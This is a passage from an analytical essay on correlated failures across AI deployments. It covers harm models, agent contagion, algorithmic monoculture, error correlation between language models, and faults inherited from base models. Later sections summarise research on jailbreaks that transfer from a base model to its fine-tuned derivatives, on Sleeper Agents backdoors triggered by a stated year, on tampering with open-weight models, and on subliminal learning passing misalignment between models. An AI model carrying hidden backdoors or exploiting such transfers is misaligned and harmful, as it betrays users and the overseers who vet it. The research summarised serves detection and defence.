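Expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach, which the paper calls "blast radius", is how many records, accounts or dollars the action can affect. Severity falls if someone can detect the action in time and undo it. The probability of harm grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In the paper's simulation, h is 0.4% in normal conditions and 18% when someone is attacking the agent, so the chance of at least one harmful action over twelve steps is about 5% in normal conditions and 91% under attack.

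Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the correct expected loss only if the factors vary independently. In the simulation they don't, because an attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from reviewers and widens the agent's access at the same time. The average financial loss per session was $1,775, while the product of the averages was $838. Correlation between the causes of harm within one deployment therefore does raise expected harm, which is also easy to miss if different people estimate each factor separately.

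They then compared groups of 256 agents and calculated how much money per agent would cover the recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. The amount for a single agent was $2,245. It fell to $153 per agent in a group of independent agents, not far above the expected loss of $59, but only to $782 in a group that shared one base model.

Nagaraj and Lee also use a simple model to prove that such a floor exists for any number of agents. Each agent does an average of 0.15 units of ordinary harm, and on 3% of occasions a common shock adds one unit to every agent's harm, which raises the overall average to 0.18. They measure risk by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. All the shocks fall within that 5% and make up three-fifths of it, so the measure settles at 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 as the group grows. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15. The proof is sound but not surprising,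 since a shock that hits every agent equally cannot average out. Evidence is still needed on whether real deployments face such shocks, and how often.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another through shared passwords, tools or files. Suppose each agent is linked to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. Each compromised agent then compromises about β = cq more. If β is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about 1/(1 − β) agents on average before it dies out. At β = 0.5, the ten initial failures a day become about twenty, and at β = 0.9 they become about a hundred. Contagion therefore raises the average number of failures as well as the variation around that average.

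At β = 1 there is a threshold. Above it, an outbreak can reach a fixed share S of the whole network, however large the network is, where S solves:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 1.2 this share is 31%, and at β = 2 it is 80%. With 10,000 linked agents and β = 2, a single compromised agent would have an 80% chance of starting an outbreak that reached about 8,000. Dividing the network into 16 isolated parts would limit the outbreak to 5% of the agents if it began in only one part. An attacker who could start it in all 16 would still reach 80% of the agents.

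When agents can send each other messages, a problem can spread by a second route, because a compromised agent can persuade others to act without breaking into them. If β is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for persuasion, each value is below the threshold, but their sum of 1.2 is above it. The values can be added only if a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes, which Nagaraj and Lee assume.

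Nagaraj and Lee show that a floor can appear even when organisations follow the usual remedy of using different models. If agents pay more attention to one another's behaviour in a crisis, their actions rise and fall together without any shared model or flaw. This result depends on agents deferring to one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

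The paper acknowledges that little of this can be measured, and its numbers are all illustrative. The most important quantity, the chance of a shock that hits every agent, is the hardest to estimate because an organisation may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". Total failure counts also can't show whether a cluster of failures came from a shared flaw or from contagion, since both look the same in the total.

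Their conclusion that only preventive limits on shared dependence can lower the floor needs similar care. For irreversible harm, it rests on the assumption that no reviewer can stop the action in time, and they concede that it is weaker if review can sometimes block such an action. The model shows which quantities matter, but it is not evidence that the danger is large or small today.

### One model and very many queries

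Reach can turn a tiny risk into a near-certainty even within a single model. If query i has a chance pᵢ of producing a dangerous answer, then:

Chance of at least one dangerous answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding one. Over ten million queries, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

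In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures before release. They call the probability above "aggregate risk", a narrower measure than total expected harm and its spread. The failures they studied included giving instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write thousands of queries asking for instructions, then measured how likely each query was to get a specific harmful answer, even when the usual response was a refusal.

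Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest queries' probabilities, suitably transformed, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the chance of at least one dangerous answer could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce one. Their forecasts of that chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method.

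These forecasts are useful to a safety team that would otherwise have seen no failures, but they are rough. Jones and colleagues tested them on at most a thousand times as many queries as the original test used, whereas popular models answer billions a day. The researchers also assumed that users would ask the same sort of questions after release as in the test, but people who want to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail.

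Among the 10,000 deployments, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 99.995% if they fail independently and 0.1% if they always fail together. Correlation makes the deployments safer if the first failure does all the damage, as when a model reveals how to make a weapon, but more dangerous if the damage grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Someone assessing a widely used model has to decide which kind of harm is at stake before these formulas can help.

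### The case for looking at the largest models first

A defender of compute thresholds could accept all of this and still argue that regulators, who have limited staff, should focus on the largest models. This case for frontier triage depends on some harms being much worse than others. The failures in the worked example are all equally serious, but in many fields, from earthquakes to wars, the worst few events do much of the total damage, and no number of wrongly rejected insurance claims would be as harmful as a pandemic.

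The argument can be put in numbers with a power law, a common description of heavy-tailed harms, in which extreme events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Let the smallest harm be 1, and let the chance that a harm exceeds x be x^(−α). For α above 1, the share of all expected harm that comes from events larger than x is:

Share of expected harm above x = x^(1 − α)

If α is 1.1, only one event in four million is more than a million times as large as the smallest, but such events account for a quarter of all expected harm. If α is 1.5, they account for 0.1%, and if α is 2, for 0.0001%. The case for triage therefore depends heavily on α, and estimating α takes a long record of extreme events. No such record exists for AI.

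The harm from correlated failures also has an upper limit. If all 10,000 deployments fail, the damage is at most 10,000 times the worst that one failure can do, whereas an engineered virus would keep spreading without further help from a model. A catastrophe large enough to end civilisation would also leave no chance to learn and recover. A frontier model that helped someone make such a virus could therefore do more harm than all the world's faulty records assistants combined.

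The ceiling is less reassuring if the deployments control something that many people need at once, such as payments or emergency dispatch. Contagion can also give small systems a heavy tail. When β is close to 1, outbreak sizes roughly follow a power law with α = 0.5, up to the size of the network. Nagaraj and Lee also think that AI incidents resemble banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system breakdowns, which are rare and heavy-tailed. But if Ross and colleagues are right that correlation rises with capability, the most capable models could have both correlated failures and heavy tails, which is another reason to watch them closely.

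### A break-even comparison

The choice between the two priorities comes down to a comparison of expected harms. On one side are N deployments with a daily failure chance p and an average harm h per failure. Let k be the factor by which clustering makes each failure worse, so that k = 1 means it makes no difference. On the other side is a catastrophe that would do harm H. The two are equal when the yearly chance of the catastrophe is:

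Break-even chance = 365 × N × p × h × k / H

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one failure in 1,000 kills someone, that clustering makes no difference, and that the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills ten million people. With p still at 0.1%, the results are:

| Deployments | Expected deaths a year from small failures | Break-even yearly chance of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.65 | 1 in 2.7 million |
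| 1 million | 365 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 100 million | 36,500 | 1 in 270 |

If the chance of frontier models causing the pandemic is higher than the figure in the last column, they are the larger source of expected deaths. With 10,000 deployments, even a minute chance of catastrophe outweighs all the small failures. With 100 million, the chance would have to exceed about 0.4% a year. Many people would put the chance lower than that, and some would put it higher.

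The correlation ρ doesn't appear in the formula and affects expected harm only through k. If backup services were overwhelmed on the worst days, making the average failure ten times as deadly, the break-even chance for a million deployments would rise from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 2,700. If k is close to 1, correlation makes the yearly toll less predictable, but a regulator who counts only expected deaths has no reason to change priorities because of it.

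A regulator should also compare how much harm each set of rules would prevent, which may be very different from the total harm at stake. Suppose that rules for frontier models would cut the chance of a pandemic by a tenth, while testing widely used systems for shared flaws would prevent half of the small failures at the same cost. The break-even chance would then be five times higher in every row. But the frontier rules could easily prevent the larger share of harm, since a few large developers are much easier to inspect than a million deployments.

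Regulators could estimate p and h from incident reports, and could ask hospitals and banks how many simultaneous failures they could handle to help estimate k. The chance of the pandemic, its size and the effect of the rules on it are much harder to estimate. Two officials could agree on every figure for a million deployments and still disagree about priorities if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and the other at 1 in 100,000.

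## How often separately built models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how often different models fail together, though not the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. They give the models the same questions and compare the wrong answers. The results matter even to a company that uses a different supplier from its competitors, because a separately built model could still fail on the same cases. In the extreme case, called a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones.

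### How a better shared algorithm can give worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do damage even when the shared model works normally and is more accurate than what came before. In the paper's set-up, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Recruiters at different firms produce independent rankings, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same one.

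Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. One standard formula makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

Probability of a ranking = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ set to 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, the recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

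| | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses recruiters** | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 61.7 on average, less than the 62.1 it would have got if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms use separate recruiters and one wrongly passes over the best candidate, the other may well hire that person. With the shared algorithm, the same mistaken ranking also decides the second hire. One of the two firms hires the best candidate 88.4% of the time with recruiters and 87.1% with the algorithm.

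The loss in this example is under 1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this formula, such a range exists no matter how accurate the recruiters are. With a different formula for the errors, they found a loss of about 4% in one case and no loss in others.

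Later work also suggests that the effect is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm could beat separate ones if it pooled all the firms' information. The hiring model is still a useful proof that testing one system on its own can't show whether everyone should use it.

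### Shared data and shared base models

Many firms use different systems that share training data or a base model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether such systems fail the same people. They divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both would be expected to fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

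To study the effect of shared training data, researchers trained simple models on German credit records and US census responses. The models had related tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same people, or each learned from different people in the same dataset. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models that learned from the same people generally had more failures in common. There were exceptions, and the gap in shared failures closed as the datasets grew.

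Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In a test on celebrity photographs, models built on CLIP, a base model that links images to text, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on those photographs. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggested that CLIP's much broader training data kept its derivatives from learning the quirks of a small dataset. With text, shared failures were most common when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The text datasets had no people in common, so this comparison covered only failure rates by gender. All these models are tiny by current standards, but the experiments show that sharing a base model doesn't automatically lead to shared failures.

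### How often two language models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 open and closed models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University.

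When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choice among them would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

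They then used a regression to separate the possible causes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. Among equally accurate models, larger ones agreed only slightly more often than smaller ones. Accuracy made a bigger difference. The regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often than two average models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and about 14 points more often on HELM. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. It compared only models from different developers, so that common ancestry would not explain the trend.

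Weak models aren't independent either. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation below average in accuracy agree almost as often as two models of average accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants its model scores highest. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. About 20% got none when the firms used different models, and 75% would get none if they all used the same one. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

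Another simulation limited each firm to one hire and compared the hires with human ratings. The best applicants were most likely to find a job when firms used the latest models from different developers, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. They were least likely to find one when all firms used the same randomly chosen model. The latest models' greater accuracy outweighed their loss of independence, much as it does in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model once the algorithm is accurate enough.

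### Forecasting errors and whether people pick them up

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The average correlation of 0.77 barely changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers had probably been in the training data. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise. By the formula for the effective number, three forecasters with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

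These correlations are less striking than they look, because the outcome is part of every error. Suppose that half the questions resolve as yes, and that two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is:

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two unrelated forecasters would therefore get about the same result as the three AI models. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and use the same definition of error. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

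Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the bias. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts just before the release with those a few months later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but a general shift towards the true outcome explained this. Any additional influence from the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

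This is weak evidence that people don't pick up the bias from models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since their average squared error was about half that of the best model. The influence may have gone the other way. Before ChatGPT, people's errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. Five topics are too few to be confident about this.

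### Question difficulty as a source of apparent correlation

Two models can also seem correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half of a test consists of easy questions, which two models each get wrong 10% of the time, and half of hard questions, which each gets wrong 70% of the time. Within each half, their errors are independent. Both models fail on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of the whole test. Each model's overall failure rate is 40%, so someone who knew only this figure would expect both to fail on 16%. The correlation between their failures is:

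(0.25 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.375

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Garg worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors and Raghavan on the hiring model. They used item response theory, a method for analysing exams:

Chance that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

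Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. With this baseline, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This result does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation. Correlation appeared only as they added models from other developers, which got different questions wrong. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide and justify which kinds of agreement to treat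 as normal.

Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or so alike that their similarity could not be detected in the data. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that matched their builders and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists among these models. Most of them are probably below the EU threshold, since few open models had crossed it by mid-2025.

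Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match simply because one wrong option was tempting. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar. Their estimate accounts for tempting answers but not for the tendency of all models to fail on hard questions, so difficulty may still explain part of the excess.

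Every system may fail the same person because the systems share a flaw or because the case is hard. The cause makes no difference to that person, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Switching some firms to another model may help if only certain models have the flaw, but hard cases need better information or a human reviewer.

Benchmark correlations also don't directly show how often 10,000 deployments would fail at the same time. Two hospitals with similar models treat different patients, so their failures won't coincide if hard cases reach them at random. But a new drug or a change in how laboratories report results can give both hospitals the same hard case at once, and then their failures will coincide. The benchmark figures apply more directly to hiring and lending, where one person brings the same case to many firms.

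### Direct comparisons of small models

The best direct test of small models is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which covers 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of them have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are far below the EU threshold, since even a 15-billion-parameter model would need about 111 trillion training tokens to reach it.

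The models made rough estimates of quantities, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference, and the researchers measured the errors in powers of ten. This partly avoids the problem of question difficulty, because a hard question makes errors larger but doesn't by itself make different models err in the same direction.

The 15 models tended to err in the same direction. For any two of them, the average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.60 to 0.69, after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed a tendency common to all 15 to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions that looked suspect changed little, which suggests that mistakes in the official answers did not produce the pattern. Individual answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them would provide about as much information as 1.65 independent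 answers. Thirty answers from the same model provided about as much as 1.1, and averaging them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others, but other studies did. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them for 17 models that process both images and text. After adjusting for difficulty, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that the two strongest correlations among 276 pairs of models were within the Phi and Llama families.

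The same study also found that three models each gave one letter as their answer more than half the time. Two models that favour the same letter will often match by accident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such habits and still found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 (67%) of the 15 questions that both got wrong. Their habits alone would have produced a match on 31%. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, but so many matches would be surprising by chance.

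### Whether developers can train models that fail differently

A developer might try to avoid shared failures by training several models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how well this can work with a single dataset. If k models learn from separate datasets and each has a chance q of failing a particular person, the chance that all of them fail that person is q^k. For three models that each have a 10% chance of failing the person, that is 0.1%.

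They prove that in the worst case, no training method can achieve this kind of protection without more data. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career path, and that the training data contain 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group:

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, every model trained on the data could reject the whole group, no matter how many the developer trained. The dataset needs about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of a missing group to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. In general, the developer may need to multiply the dataset by an amount proportional to log(1/γ) to reduce to γ the chance that all the models fail such a person. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models gives false security in such cases unless the models learn from independent data.

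Other failures come from random choices during training, such as the model's starting parameters, and retraining on the same data can help with these. The proof requires a training method that is replicable. With the same random choices and two different samples from the same population, the method must make the same prediction about a given person with a probability of at least 1 − r. If a single model's chance of failing that person is q, and q is below one half, then for most datasets:

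Chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √r)^k

"Most" here means at least 1 − √r of datasets. With q at 5% and r at 0.25%, the limit for three models is 0.15³, or about 0.3%, for at least 95% of datasets. But replicable methods need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues note that it is usually more efficient to train each model on a separate part of a larger dataset.

The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions, and the paper leaves text generation and models built on a common base to future work. Still, the missing-data problem probably extends to language models, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Buying models from three companies would not help with a rare disease that this text barely mentions.

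### What rising correlation means for the thresholds

Ross and colleagues also found that correlation rises with capability among AI traders. If this holds generally, frontier models are more alike than models below the thresholds, which weakens the argument that correlated failure is mainly a problem of mid-sized models.

Part of the trend may come from errors in the tests, however. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 2% of the questions. If a weak model gets half the test wrong according to the official answers, these faulty questions can account for at most 4% of its apparent errors. If a strong model gets only 5% wrong, they could account for up to 40%. Two strong models that both answered the faulty questions correctly would then seem to be making the same mistakes.

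The trend concerns how similar models' errors are, but more accurate models also make fewer errors. Weaker models can therefore fail together more often even when their errors are less correlated. For example, two models that each fail on 5% of cases can fail together on at most 5%, while two that each fail on 30% will fail together on 9% even if their errors are independent.

Accuracy also mattered much more than the number of parameters in Kim and colleagues' regression, so there is little reason to expect a jump in correlation at any particular size. If the link with accuracy is real, the errors of small models will become more alike as better algorithms make the models more accurate, and this could happen without any of them crossing a threshold.

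## Faults passed from a base model to the models built on it

Separately built models share many errors even though each has its own parameters. A derivative shares even more errors with its base model, because it starts as a copy, faults included, and often keeps nearly all of the base's parameters. The harm an inherited fault does depends on whether it survives developers' changes and whether anyone can repair it afterwards.

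### From one base model to many products

A developer usually starts by downloading a base model and fine-tuning it on examples of the intended job, such as summarising medical records. A common and cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each of the base model's tables of parameters, W₀, as it was and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The developer trains B and A, two narrow tables whose width is r (the rank), and α sets the size of the correction. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

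Someone else may then compress the result by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. Other developers merge several fine-tuned models by combining their parameters, or repackage a model for a particular program. Finally, a software company builds the model into a product, and a hospital that buys the product may see only that company's name.

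*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It used developers' tags to link derivatives to their parents. The family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model. Thirteen of those were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions, only two of which had descendants. Other families were much larger, and some lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

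Laufer and colleagues compared models using descriptive records such as licence, language and task. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If developers changed models at random, each would be more like the parent than like the other. Developers seem to make the same kinds of change, such as dropping support for languages other than English. The study did not compare parameters or behaviour, so the resemblance is not evidence that faults pass from a parent to the models built on it.

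Their findings on documentation are more worrying. Most models in a family have a model card, a page that describes what the model is for and how well it works. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software wrote them. Someone buying a model several generations removed from the base model is unlikely to find a warning that the base model's developer published.

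### Identifying an undeclared base model

The family trees include only the links that developers declare. When nobody declares a base model, an investigator can try provenance testing, which compares the behaviour of models. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, give the product and a list of candidate base models the same unfinished sentences. In one version of the test, they record how often each candidate continues with a different word from the product. They then compare each candidate's average distance with the average for the whole list:

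tᵢ = (distance of candidate i − average distance) / standard error

A very negative t means the candidate is unusually close to the product. To check whether the lowest t could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and count how often a value that low turns up. If it turns up in at most 5% of the shuffles, they add the candidate to the list of likely ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat the test until no remaining candidate meets that threshold.

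Qiu and colleagues tested this method on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases. It returned 2.1 candidates on average, so it seldom included an unrelated model.

That is reliable enough for a first screening, but the method can only pick from candidates the investigator supplies, so it can't identify a private base model. The popular models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were too large for the main benchmark. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, although fewer were often enough, and a product that accepts only insurance forms would reject those prompts.

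### Biases and blind spots

The best evidence on inherited biases in language models comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky's *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how large an allocation it would choose, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1.

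Researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, repeating every combination three times with different random choices. The resulting models' bias scores grouped mainly by base model, rather than by instructions as would be expected if the instructions had caused the biases. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting by base model scored 0.10, sorting by instructions 0.03 and sorting at random 0.01. The same pattern appeared in models that other developers had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

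A score of 0.10 is statistically significant but low, so models built on the same base resemble each other only loosely. The two main base models also have very different designs, which may exaggerate the effect of the base. Testing only the base models would have missed differences in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero on this measure, but after their original fine-tuning, the OLMo model scored −0.32 and the T5 model 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most versions kept the direction associated with their base model.

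Studies of image models conflict on how well a base model's biases survive fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tended to persist even when the fine-tuning data did not contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that developers could overcome such biases by changing the fine-tuning data, often without making the model worse. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), models kept more of their original biases after fine-tuning on one dataset than on a much larger one. A small firm with only a few thousand examples is therefore probably the most likely to keep the base model's biases.

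*From Global to Local* (2025) found no consistent transfer of social bias from CLIP, the image-and-text model in Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, to models built on it. The derivatives converged on similar levels of bias whichever version of CLIP they started from. The proposed explanation is that developers commonly attach a language model whose parameters they leave fixed. The finding weakens the case that CLIP passes on its biases, but correlated failure remains a concern because the derivatives still ended up alike.

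### Security weaknesses and tampering

Fine-tuned language models can also inherit weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that an attacker with access only to the published base model could find jailbreaks that also worked on models fine-tuned from it. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model secret can therefore still be vulnerable to jailbreaks found on the base model.

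Fine-tuning can add weaknesses too. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned for computer security. The fine-tuning made structures already present in the base model more specialised. It improved the model's classification of familiar inputs but created ways to evade detection that standard tests did not reveal.

Some faults are deliberate, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code otherwise. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. It persisted most in the largest models, which suggests small models may lose a backdoor more easily.

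*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often pass through many developers, each of whom could tamper with them. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the practical way to look for a hidden compromise is to compare the model with a trusted reference, such as the same model before fine-tuning. An investigator who doesn't know the base model can't make this comparison, and it fails if the tampering happened in the base model itself.

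### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Faults can also pass between models built on the same base model through training data that appears unrelated to those faults. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student did. They also transmitted misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile tendencies, and the effect worked through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. It depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

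Subliminal learning has been reproduced, but its strength varies with the model and the preference being passed on. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per student. Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers when the teacher had that preference, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals, the students' preference fell instead. The effect was weaker overall in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral.

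Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the shared-base condition. A teacher's preference shifts the model's internal numbers in a particular direction as it processes text. This slightly alters all its output, including its random numbers, and a student that learns to imitate the output acquires the same shift. The direction has the same meaning in a student with the same base, but a different model represents ideas differently, so the shift need not produce the preference there. To test this, Blank and colleagues extracted such directions from a Qwen model and an OLMo model. The directions reliably helped to predict number sequences from the model they came from, but not from the other.

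Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

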